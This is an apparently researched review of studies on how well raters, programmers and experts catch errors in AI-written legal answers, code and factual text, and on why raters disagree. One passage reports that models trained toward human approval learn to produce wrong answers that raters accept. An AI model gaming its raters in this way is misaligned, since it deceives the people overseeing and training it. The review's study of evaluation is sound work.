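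An online search could also mislead the rater. South Korea reorganized its fire codes in 2022, but Chae and colleagues found that search engines often still ranked the old codes highest. The agency's answers cite the relevant provisions, so the researchers could use software to find likely matches in a collection of current law and then check them by hand. Their method doesn't show that non-lawyers could grade legal answers reliably, because the agency's officers had already done the legal reasoning, and matching their citations to the law is simpler than judging a model's whole answer.

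Reference answers also go out of date. Chlapanis and colleagues note that their solutions reflect the law in the year of each exam and may no longer be valid. In an American law exam described by LLRX, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about when courts defer to government agencies, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A rater using a solution written before that decision could have marked the answer correct.

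It can be worth paying an expert to answer an exam question or a common enquiry because many raters can use the answer. A lawyer reviewing a draft for a client usually has no such answer to compare it with, so they must find the relevant law, check that it is still in force and read it.

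## Do experienced programmers find the bugs in model-written code?

A programmer who reviews model-written code can do something that a lawyer or physician cannot do with a draft, which is to run it and see what happens. If the program crashes or gives a wrong result, the reviewer has found an error without having to spot it in the text. But each run tests only one input. The following Python function should return `True` if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and `False` otherwise:

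```python
def has_close_pair(numbers, threshold):
    for a in numbers:
        for b in numbers:
            if a != b and abs(a - b) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

With a threshold of 2, the function correctly returns `False` for the list [1, 5, 9] and `True` for [1, 5, 6]. A reviewer who stopped after these two tests would accept it. But it also returns `False` for [5, 5, 9], even though the distance between the two fives is 0. The condition `a != b` prevents the function from comparing an entry with itself, but it also skips any two entries with the same value. To catch the bug by testing, the reviewer has to think to try a list with a repeated number. The bug comes from an example in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), where a language model made the same mistake in a line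 of code meant to check such a function.

A wrong program can also pass a fuller set of tests. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a Java library, where a function returned a stored piece of text without checking that the text existed. One AI repair system treated returning the text as the mistake, and its repair was wrong but passed every available test. Another system correctly added the missing check. A reviewer who relied on the tests would have accepted either repair.

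Tests usually check that a program does what it should, so they can miss a security flaw that lets an attacker do something else. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, describes a benchmark called BaxBench in which models write the server side of web applications. BaxBench's creators attacked the programs that worked correctly and succeeded against about half of them.

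### Fifty minutes per review

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested how well experienced programmers find bugs in model-written code. They recruited reviewers from the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

Some contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug. Others reviewed the altered code, taking a median of about 50 minutes per example. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them. Contractors who did not know who had written each review then judged whether it mentioned the planted bug.

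The reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. Both models are from the GPT-4 family, and the researchers had trained CriticGPT to criticize code. The choice of bugs should, if anything, have favoured the reviewers, because the researchers had asked the contractors who planted the bugs to check that a model missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this.

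After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the gap, starting with the most important:

1. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments.
2. Some lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made code.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to find.

The models' advantage over the contractors in finding planted bugs may come as much from a tendency to raise more problems as from skill. A longer list of problems is more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include problems that don't exist. On another set of faulty programs, the models raised many more false or trivial problems than the contractors did. The study did not measure how often people and models objected to code without bugs, so it can't show how much of the models' advantage came from better detection.

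Contractors wrote better reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. These reviews covered the serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's own, and much more fully than reviews by contractors working alone. They also contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's.

One of the paper's examples shows how knowledge of a common flaw could help. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with `/safedir`. The function would correctly handle a file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder, but it would also open a file in `/safedir_old`, because that name begins the same way. CriticGPT noticed the flaw, although it exaggerated other problems in the code. A programmer who had seen this flaw before would probably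 recognize it quickly, while one who hadn't would need to think of testing a similarly named folder.

McAleese and colleagues say that one could surely find people who would outperform the models of the time. They describe their reviewers as representative of the experienced contractors who were producing ChatGPT's training data, not as the best available programmers. The study had no comparison group of beginners or of specialists in the relevant libraries, so it does not show how much five years of Python experience helped.

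Models have improved since 2024, but finding some bugs still requires knowledge that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a mistake in the leap-year rule. Four AI systems then reviewed five functions whose bugs depended on the rules of a particular field, but they had no description of what the code should do. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the system. A programmer from outside the field might have similar difficulty, though these experiments had no human reviewers.

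### Errors in answers that raters had approved

OpenAI's raters also missed errors that nobody had planted. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT examine a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another rater reviewed both the answer and the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without criticism from a model, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

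These percentages do not measure the effect of the criticism alone, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those answers probably contained more errors to begin with. Some raters may also have believed a mistaken criticism. Still, the result suggests that a second rater who reads an approved answer without help will often miss what the first one missed.

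Missed errors matter more when developers use the ratings for training, because a model can learn to produce wrong answers that raters approve of. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that student programmers misjudged more of a model's programs after researchers had trained it towards human approval.

### Programmers who could test the answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to judge answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Eleven were students and one was a software engineer, and all had three to eight years of programming experience. For each question, they saw one answer by ChatGPT and one by a person, without being told which was which. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

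The participants failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look for the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. Every participant tested code from at least one answer, but they still missed many errors.

Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' expertise in a topic and whether they missed an incorrect answer, although half of the participants blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have been too small to detect a real effect. Seven participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, logical explanations had persuaded them.

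The researchers' own analysis of 517 ChatGPT answers helps explain why running code was not enough. They found errors in 52% of the answers, which came from GPT-3.5, so this rate does not describe current models. Of the incorrect answers, 54% reflected a misunderstanding of the question or a concept in it, while only 28% contained faulty code. Syntax errors, which stop a program from running at all, made up just 2% of the code errors, compared with 48% for wrong logic.

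Testing does little to expose a misunderstanding, because code can work and still solve the wrong problem. In one case, someone asked why the file-upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT suggested checking the file's location and other possible causes, but the page's code was missing a label for the upload field. A rater could confirm that ChatGPT's suggestions were valid and still miss that they didn't answer the question. Finding this error requires reading the question closely and understanding how the page works.

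Time and difficulty limit reviewers too. In another test, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to each of several programming-contest problems, one right and one wrong. The contractors had 20 minutes per problem to choose the right one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems became harder, and comments from an early model critic did not help significantly. The experiment had no comparison group that could run the code, so it does not show how much testing would have helped.

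### Checking the checks

Models can also write the tests, but then a programmer has to judge whether the tests are right. Kaufman and colleagues studied this with assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. Their 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions about short Python functions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier project, and about half were wrong.

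Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. This hit rate of 49% and false-alarm rate of about 26% give a d′ of about 0.6, close to the estimate for the crowdworkers who checked story summaries for Krishna and colleagues. The tasks differ too much to conclude that the two groups were equally skilled, but most of the programmers in this study had relevant experience and still found it hard to distinguish correct assertions from incorrect ones.

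The hardest example involved a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The incorrect assertion gave [1, 1] as the result, so it would have failed on a working function. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion realized it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Participants also did badly on the function that looks for numbers close together, where about 18% recognized the incorrect assertion.

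Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or experience with assertions predicted accuracy. This suggests that a few more years of experience make little difference on this kind of task, but most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience, so the study did not compare complete beginners with veterans. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

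Participants took an average of 123 seconds to correctly reject an assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Careful reading may have helped them find errors, or they may have needed extra time to confirm a problem they had already noticed. The researchers' interviews with ten other programmers offer some support for the second explanation. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it.

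This habit limits how much testing can help a review. A test can confirm in seconds that repeated numbers cause trouble, but a programmer who doesn't already suspect this may never try them. In the interviews, programmers found errors more easily when they could compare the assertion with the description piece by piece and notice a missing requirement.

Some assertions came with a model-written comment describing what they checked, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve participants' judgements. Comments that left out part of the condition made participants more confident than no comment did (4.25 out of 5, against 3.99). Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% without a comment, though that difference could be due to chance.

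### Professional and security experience

Experiments on writing code with AI give indirect evidence about which kinds of experience help programmers find bugs. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelance developers to build part of a web application with user accounts. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and then checked the code for five types of vulnerability.

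Among the 138 developers whose programs worked, those with more programming experience tended to write more secure code. About five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a vulnerability by 43% according to the paper's text, but by 23% according to its results table. Either way, experience explained only a small part of the variation between developers.

Developers with security experience avoided an average of 1.95 of the five vulnerabilities, compared with 2.20 for those without it, a difference that was not significant. But Jost and colleagues counted anyone who had taken a security course or worked on security in their spare time as experienced. Only three of the 159 participants had a degree in IT security and four had a certificate, so the result doesn't show that general developers are as good as security specialists.

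Eleven participants said they had used their knowledge or experience to check Gemini's suggestions. Another said they did not know enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure. These comments fit the idea that experience helps people review AI-written code, but the experiment did not measure how many of Gemini's errors the developers noticed, and their scores also reflect the code they wrote themselves.

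An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Jost and colleagues summarize, found that people with security experience were less likely to trust and copy an AI assistant's code. Among the 47 students and professionals who took part, those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall. *Beyond Passing Tests* adds that they were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Security experience may therefore make reviewers more suspicious, but not necessarily better at detecting errors.

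Professional developers can overlook security even when they know it matters. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professionals completed tasks that required ready-made security functions, with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. None wrote a fully secure solution in either condition. The researchers had told them that security would be assessed, but only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot, and many did not realize that their final code was insecure.

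Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may make them look at it longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners with an average of seven years' industry experience. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it had this label. However, their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they did not read the code more closely.

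Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the reviews realistic but did not record how many the participants found, so the extra time may not have led to better detection. Fourteen participants consulted the prompt shown with the labelled code, and some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. This could help with the misunderstandings in Kabir and colleagues' study.

### Judging with the bug already known

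Raters have an easier task when someone has already identified the bug. When McAleese and colleagues' contractors compared reviews of faulty code, they agreed more often if they had a description of the bug. They agreed particularly well on whether a review mentioned the described bug, and less well on whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. The description may not explain all of the difference, because the cases with descriptions contained planted bugs and the others came from ordinary ChatGPT answers. Like a reference answer in legal evaluation, a bug description gives raters something definite to look for.

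Nguyen Tung and colleagues gave their raters even more help. They collected 1,756 explanations that AI systems had written for their repairs to faulty programs. Two raters with three to five years' experience in programming and program repair judged whether each explanation was correct. The raters first completed a tutorial, and for each explanation they had the bug report, the tests that the faulty program failed and the developer's fix. If they disagreed or one was unsure, a third person with more than five years' experience joined the discussion.

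The two raters reached a kappa of 0.78 before these discussions. The final label was "incorrect" for 69% of the explanations. If each rater had initially used that label about as often, this kappa would mean they agreed on roughly 91% of cases. Each judgement took about three minutes on average, compared with about 50 minutes for a review in McAleese and colleagues' study.

Being able to see the developer's fix probably explains much of the difference in time. In one case, a program ignored certain items that a user had typed, and the developer corrected it by moving one line of code. A rater who could see that change only had to check whether the AI's explanation described the same problem and a suitable solution. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers had to find the problem themselves and then write about it.

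Nguyen Tung and colleagues did not have anyone judge the explanations without the tutorial, the tests or the fix, so their study did not measure how much each helped. A bug can also have several valid fixes, so two raters who relied too heavily on the developer's fix could agree with each other while wrongly rejecting a valid alternative.

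## Why do qualified raters disagree about factual errors?

Nguyen Tung and colleagues' raters could compare each explanation with the developer's fix. Raters of ordinary long answers rarely have such a definite reference, and they often disagree even when they know the subject. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem when they built HaluQuestQA, a collection of 698 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with one answer by a Reddit user and one by a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

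The researchers hired three experts in each of seven fields, all with degrees in their field. The experts marked five types of error: false assumptions in the question, false statements, irrelevant material, omissions, and unhelpful references or examples. They also said which answer they preferred. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law and averaged 0.36.

The paper's appendix explains that these scores measure agreement about which answer was better overall, not agreement about errors. They cover only about 15% of the questions, or 13 to 17 per field. If those questions had the same mix of preferences as the rest, the physicists preferred the same answer about 56% of the time and the lawyers about 89%.

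Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of identifying fine-grained errors. That may be right, but we can't test it by measuring how often experts prefer the same answer. Two experts can find the same mistakes and still prefer different answers, for example because one cares more about clarity. The experts often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding when they explained their choices.

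### Where the disagreements come from

Raters can disagree about a single answer in several ways. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct 150 Chinese-language answers from the Mu-SHROOM collection. Four people rewrote each answer. Earlier raters had highlighted the errors in the same answers, a method known as span annotation.

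One of the answers lists *Russian Ark* among the films of the Russian director Andrei Konchalovsky and dates it to 2011, but Alexander Sokurov directed that film and released it in 2002. One of the four raters left the title in. Subject knowledge or a quick search would have prevented this mistake.

The same answer spells Konchalovsky's name in slightly different Chinese characters from the question. Participants disagreed about whether this was an error because they had different thresholds for what counts as one, so knowing more about film would not settle the matter. In a similar case in HaluQuestQA, an expert cited the World Nuclear Association in marking as false the statement that uranium is "a fairly rare element". Another expert might accept "fairly rare" as a loose description in an answer for beginners. Instructions on how to treat spelling variants and loose wording can reduce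 this kind of disagreement.

Raters who agree that something is wrong may still highlight different amounts of text, such as a noun, a phrase or the whole sentence. In the Konchalovsky answer, the earlier raters disagreed about whether to highlight percent signs and brackets in a passage of nonsense. Their majority label also covered only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer", although Konchalovsky is a producer. Expertise would not help here, but a rule about how much text to mark would.

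Raters can also disagree about how to categorize an error. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, hired two linguistics experts to check summaries of news articles, two attorneys for legislative bills and two doctors for medical papers. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 XL, an older Google model, had written the summaries. The experts first marked sentences that the source did not support, then decided whether each error misrepresented something in the source or added something new. The two experts sometimes chose different categories, most often for news, and the researchers found that some of these sentences did both. Letting raters choose both categories would remove some of this disagreement, even if the raters knew no more about the subject.

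Raters may also consult different sources. Ramprasad and colleagues had a separate category for statements that used to be true, such as one naming a former president as the current one. A rater who finds an old web page could accept such a statement, while another who finds a newer page could reject it.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) compared how medical experts and fact-checkers judged 834 doubtful passages from chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The experts could rely on their training, while the fact-checkers had to find published evidence. An expert and a fact-checker agreed about 73% of the time. In about 18% of comparisons only the expert saw an error, and in 9% only the fact-checker did. Different evidence probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because two fact-checkers who reviewed the same passage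 disagreed 33% of the time. Training could reduce disagreement by giving all raters the same list of approved sources.

Finally, experts in the field may be divided, as Swiss lawyers are over when the country's Private International Law Act governs an arbitration clause. More expertise may increase disagreement on such questions, because only a specialist knows that two answers are defensible. This cause may be less common than it seems, at least in medicine, where physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed about as often on questions with no settled answer as on questions with no uncertainty.

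Raters can disagree with their own earlier judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement between experts must come from the same inconsistency, which neither qualifications nor guidelines are likely to remove completely.

### Rewriting the answer instead of marking it

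Liu and colleagues expected people to find more errors when they had to correct an answer than when they only highlighted mistakes. They counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that at least half of the raters had deleted or highlighted. The average per answer was 269 for rewriting and 195 for highlighting. When they counted only the tokens that every rater had deleted or highlighted, the averages were 157 and 30. Average agreement between raters, not corrected for chance, was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting.

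This comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. The rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o, while the earlier raters could use only Wikipedia. Up to six people had highlighted each answer, and six people are less likely than four to all agree. The 0.462 figure is also surprisingly low, since raters flipping a coin for each token would agree half the time. The researchers had to reconstruct it from the published share of raters who marked each token, which may have introduced error.

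Participants can also delete more text without finding more errors. One answer stated that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, and that this film won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* but no longer belonged in the answer. Liu and colleagues' method counts all the words in the deleted sentence as errors.

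Subject knowledge may also have affected how much text participants deleted in the experiment. Those from outside computer science, most of whom had studied humanities, deleted about 25% more than the computer scientists. Liu and colleagues suggest that this group knew more about the history and art in many of the questions. Using Google rather than GPT-4o made no significant difference to how much participants deleted.

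### How much expertise helps

If missing knowledge were the main cause of disagreement, raters would agree much more often within their own field. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The researchers repeated part of a 2022 study in which two raters checked 300 computer-generated definitions of scientific terms for factual errors and scored the severity of any they found from 1 to 4.

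Florescu and colleagues followed the original instructions closely but hired two doctoral students in psychology. They then gave the medical definitions to two medical students and the physics definitions to a physics student and a physicist with a doctorate-level background.

| Raters | Definitions | Alpha, error or no error | Alpha, severity | Flagged by only one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 300 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 20% |
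| Psychology students | 300 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 24% |
| Medical students | 174 (medicine) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 14% |
| Physics pair | 42 (physics) | 0.79 | 0.37 | 2% |

The pairs with subject knowledge agreed more often about whether a definition was wrong. However, Florescu and colleagues do not give the psychology students' agreement on the medical and physics definitions alone, so those definitions may have been easier to judge. A single different judgement could also have changed the physics result substantially. Of the 42 definitions, both raters flagged 39, both passed two, and they disagreed about one. If one rater had flagged one of the two that both passed, alpha would have fallen from 0.79 to about 0.48.

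Subject knowledge helped raters less in agreeing on how severe an error was. In their feedback, the raters said they had difficulty with incomplete definitions and slight inaccuracies. One medical student explained that medical information should be complete and precise, which is a stricter standard than the instructions set. All the raters wanted clearer examples of each level of inaccuracy. They therefore seem to have disagreed partly because they used different thresholds, which better instructions could bring closer together.

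Changing the raters also changed which system looked best. In the original study, both raters flagged 16% of the first system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the first system went from clearly the best to slightly the worst.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* directly tests whether specialists agree on difficult texts. Five political scientists with doctorates judged whether texts concerned a given topic, with two assigned to one topic and three to the other. The topics were climate security and fiscal policy. For each, the researchers chose ten texts on which 13 language models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts with most model agreement and 60% on those with least, not much more than the 50% expected from random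 yes-or-no labeling.

The three doctoral students who coded the same texts showed the same fall, from 93% to 60%. Subject knowledge does not seem to have resolved whatever made those texts difficult. But there were only 40 texts, all from the two extremes. The experts were also sorting texts by topic, and a factual claim is often easier to settle because a rater can look it up.

Clearer rules did help the doctoral students. On another topic, they added better definitions, explicit rules about what to count and advice on mixed cases to the coding instructions, and agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. New raters might improve less, because the students had written the revisions themselves and were reading the texts for a second time.

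Agreement can be very high when raters share both the rules and the evidence. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators judged answers from 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence. Under their instructions, an invented claim stated as fact counted as a hallucination, but a wrong answer given with clear uncertainty did not. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. The verified answers had already settled most of the questions the annotators could have disagreed on, so this agreement doesn't show that they knew more than the physicians or lawyers in other studies.

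### Why kappa can be low when raters almost always agree

Some apparent disagreement comes from the statistic used to measure it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts with doctorates in tax law scored a model's summaries of issues in Italian tax cases. On the form of the writing, they gave 22 of 28 summaries the same score out of five and never differed by more than one point. Yet kappa was −0.11, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

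The published averages make it possible to work out what happened. One expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two different summaries a 4, and every other score was a 5. The calculation is:

observed agreement = 22/28 = 0.7857

chance agreement = (24/28 × 26/28) + (4/28 × 2/28) = 0.8061

κ = (0.7857 − 0.8061) / (1 − 0.8061) ≈ −0.11

Both experts gave a 5 so often that the agreement expected by chance was slightly higher than their actual agreement. If the second expert's two 4s had gone to summaries that the first expert also rated 4, kappa would have been 0.63. On another measure, both experts gave every item a 5, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

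Piccioli and colleagues therefore rely on Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that stays more stable when nearly all items get the same label. It was 0.98 for the form of the summaries. The version they used counts a 4 from one expert and a 5 from the other as nearly full agreement, which is sensible for ratings of writing but would be misleading if a 4 meant "contains an error". In that case, the experts would have flagged six summaries between them without agreeing on any, and the negative kappa would be a useful warning.

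Ramprasad and colleagues' study shows both situations. The doctors agreed on 93% of the sentences in the medical summaries, but with a kappa of only 0.11. These figures imply that the doctors would have agreed on about 92% by chance, because errors were rare. If they flagged sentences about equally often, they agreed on an error in only two or three of roughly 400 sentences and disagreed on about 28.

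The attorneys' kappa was also low, at 0.17, but rare errors explain it much less well. The linguistics experts reached a kappa of 0.65 with similar chance agreement (about 74%, against 75% for the attorneys). They gave the same label to 91% of sentences, compared with 79% for the attorneys. With only two people per field, the attorneys' more frequent disagreement could be due to the individuals as much as to the difficulty of the bills.

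### When only one rater sees the error

Researchers usually need a single label for each item. A majority vote is the simplest way to get one, but it works badly when raters miss most errors. In Cecil and Freedman's study, the raters who first read the answers included medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers. Individually, they caught only about 20% of the errors recorded in the final labels.

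Suppose three raters each catch 20% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct passages, making their mistakes independently. They read 1,000 passages, of which 300 contain an error:

| Rule for flagging a passage | Errors caught (of 300) | Correct passages flagged (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone | 60 | 14 |
| At least two of three raters | 31 | 1 |
| Any of three raters | 146 | 41 |

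The majority vote catches about half as many errors as a single rater. It misses 115 real errors that only one rater noticed, while avoiding about 40 false alarms. Almost three in four lone flags in this example are correct. Accepting all of them catches far more errors but leaves many false alarms in the data, so lone flags are better used to choose passages for a second check. Extra raters would help less if they made the same mistakes.

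Real ratings can be just as lopsided. Cecil and Freedman's first raters split on 402 passages and unanimously flagged only six. Requiring unanimous agreement would have left almost no errors in the collection. The researchers also had GPT-5 look for errors. It appeared to be right only 2% of the time when judged against the six unanimous cases, but was right 90% of the time when judged against labels that medical experts or fact-checkers had reviewed. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because its suggestions helped to decide which passages the experts and fact-checkers reviewed.

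Two experts in Piccioli and colleagues' study differed in a similar way when they listed the legal issues in 20 court decisions. One found 47 issues and the other 37, all of which were on the first expert's list. Keeping only the issues that both had found would discard the other ten. Across the full set of 50 decisions, the model found 75.5% of the issues when the researchers counted those that either expert had listed, and 84.1% when issues in the 20 shared decisions counted only if both experts had listed them. The score rose because the stricter rule removed issues that the model had missed.

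Discussion gives the lone rater a chance to explain, and it worked well for Nahum and colleagues' two experts. But a rater who has found a real error may defer to a more confident or senior colleague, and Huang and colleagues saw similar deference in their early trials. Asking raters to write down their reasons and sources before they talk would make this less likely and leave a record if they settled on the wrong answer.

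A third judge can decide without that social pressure, but the result depends on who the judge is. When two of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts reviewed the same passage, they disagreed 19% of the time. In 12% of their judgements, the experts said they needed to do more research. They sometimes recognized an error only after reading an earlier comment, so a lone rater's explanation can keep a real error from being dismissed. A persuasive but mistaken comment could also convince experts of an error that isn't there.

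A third judge who reviews only split votes will never see an error that everyone missed. GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of the 834 passages that Cecil and Freedman sent for review. They also tested their method on MedExpert, an existing set of expert-labeled medical answers. Medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the reviewed passages that GPT-5 had flagged but the original labels treated as correct. Some of these errors concerned details outside MedExpert's focus on clinical harm, such as the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, so not all of them were mistakes by the original raters.

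*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in summaries. Language models found subtle inconsistencies in data that several experts had labelled by majority vote. The reviewers of the disputed labels also disagreed with one another, partly because they defined hallucination differently. A third judge therefore needs the same clear threshold as the first two raters.

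The remaining option is to keep the disagreement. Mu-SHROOM records the share of raters who highlighted each token, so a lone rater's finding stays in the data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests reporting a range by counting every ambiguous item first as negative and then as positive. Applied to the first raters' labels in Cecil and Freedman's study, this would put the share of passages with an error between 0.3% and 23%. The range reflects the split votes, but it is too wide to be much use for comparing models, and it still leaves out any error that all the raters missed.

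Very different cases can also get the same share of votes. If one rater in six flags a passage, the score is 0.17 whether that person found a real error or misread the text. Users of the data can tell which happened only if the data includes the rater's reason and source. When the reason is a fact anyone can check, one rater with good evidence should outweigh five who noticed nothing. But forcing raters to choose one label would hide a real difference of opinion if they have read the same evidence and still disagree about a threshold or an unsettled question.

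## Does giving raters a list of error types help them find errors?

An error taxonomy lists the types of error to look for and usually defines levels of severity. It gives raters shared rules for some of the decisions they disagree on, which may help them agree. The list may also remind them to look for errors they would otherwise miss. The evidence is stronger for better agreement than for catching more errors.

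### From marked words to a score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is a taxonomy for judging translations that came out of two EU projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for the largest MQM study up to that time. Their raters read each translated segment, meaning one or more sentences, next to the source and in the context of the whole document. For each error, a rater followed three steps:

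1. Highlight the words that contain the error, or the untranslated words in the source if the translation left something out.
2. Choose a type, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or punctuation.
3. Choose a severity. A major error could confuse or mislead the reader, and a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. "Neutral" is for personal preferences.

The researchers then added up penalties of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 0 for a neutral remark. Raters marked at most five errors per segment, and a segment too garbled to analyse received a penalty of 25.

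Suppose a German leaflet tells patients to take one tablet twice a day after meals and to drink no alcohol. A system translates this as "Take two tablets twice a day and do not drinks alcohol", with no full stop. One rater might score it like this:

| Error | Type | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two" instead of "one" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "after meals" left out | Omission | Major | 5 |
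| "drinks" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
| No full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 11.1 |

A second rater who considers the omission minor would give 7.1. A third who agrees with the first but overlooks the wrong dose would give 6.1. These two scores are close, although the second rater made a defensible judgement and the third missed a dangerous mistake. A reader can tell this only from the highlighted words.

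The weights are also a choice. The MQM standard's recommended weight for a major error is 10, but Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and settled on 5, which gave a stable ranking of translation systems while still separating them. They dropped a fourth severity level, "critical", because its meaning depends on how people will use the text, though a hospital checking leaflets would probably want to include it.

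### Better raters or a better method?

Freitag and colleagues re-evaluated translations from a 2020 machine translation competition, covering 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They compared ten translations of each segment. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

Crowdworkers who had passed a proficiency test scored the translations from 0 to 6. Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, and six others used MQM. The competition had already collected its own ratings from 0 to 100. The table shows where each group ranked the human translations, with 1 as the best.

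| Raters and method | Human translations into German | Human translations into English |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (researchers and translators for German, crowdworkers for English) | 1st, 4th and 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 (one not rated) |
| Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd and 5th of 10 | 2nd and 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 | 1st and 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, MQM | 1st, 2nd and 3rd of 10 | 1st and 2nd of 10 |

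The crowdworkers and the first group of professionals used the same scale, so the difference between their ratings mostly reflects expertise. Even without a list of error types, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers gave all the systems similar scores, with averages for German from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals. They also ranked one human translation below two machine translations. Its translators had deliberately reworded an existing translation as much as possible, and the researchers suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

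MQM made little difference to how professionals ranked the ten versions. For each language, the two groups of professionals put 44 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order. Crowdworkers matched the MQM order on 41 pairs for German but only 27 for English. The competition's own ratings correlated weakly with MQM for German and negatively for English.

The paper concludes that MQM, unlike the simpler methods, showed a large gap between human and machine translation. Machine translations into German had an average penalty of 2.4, against 0.8 for the two ordinary human translations. For translations into English, the averages were 5.3 and 3.5. But professionals had already ranked the human translations first on the simple scale, so MQM only made an existing difference clearer.

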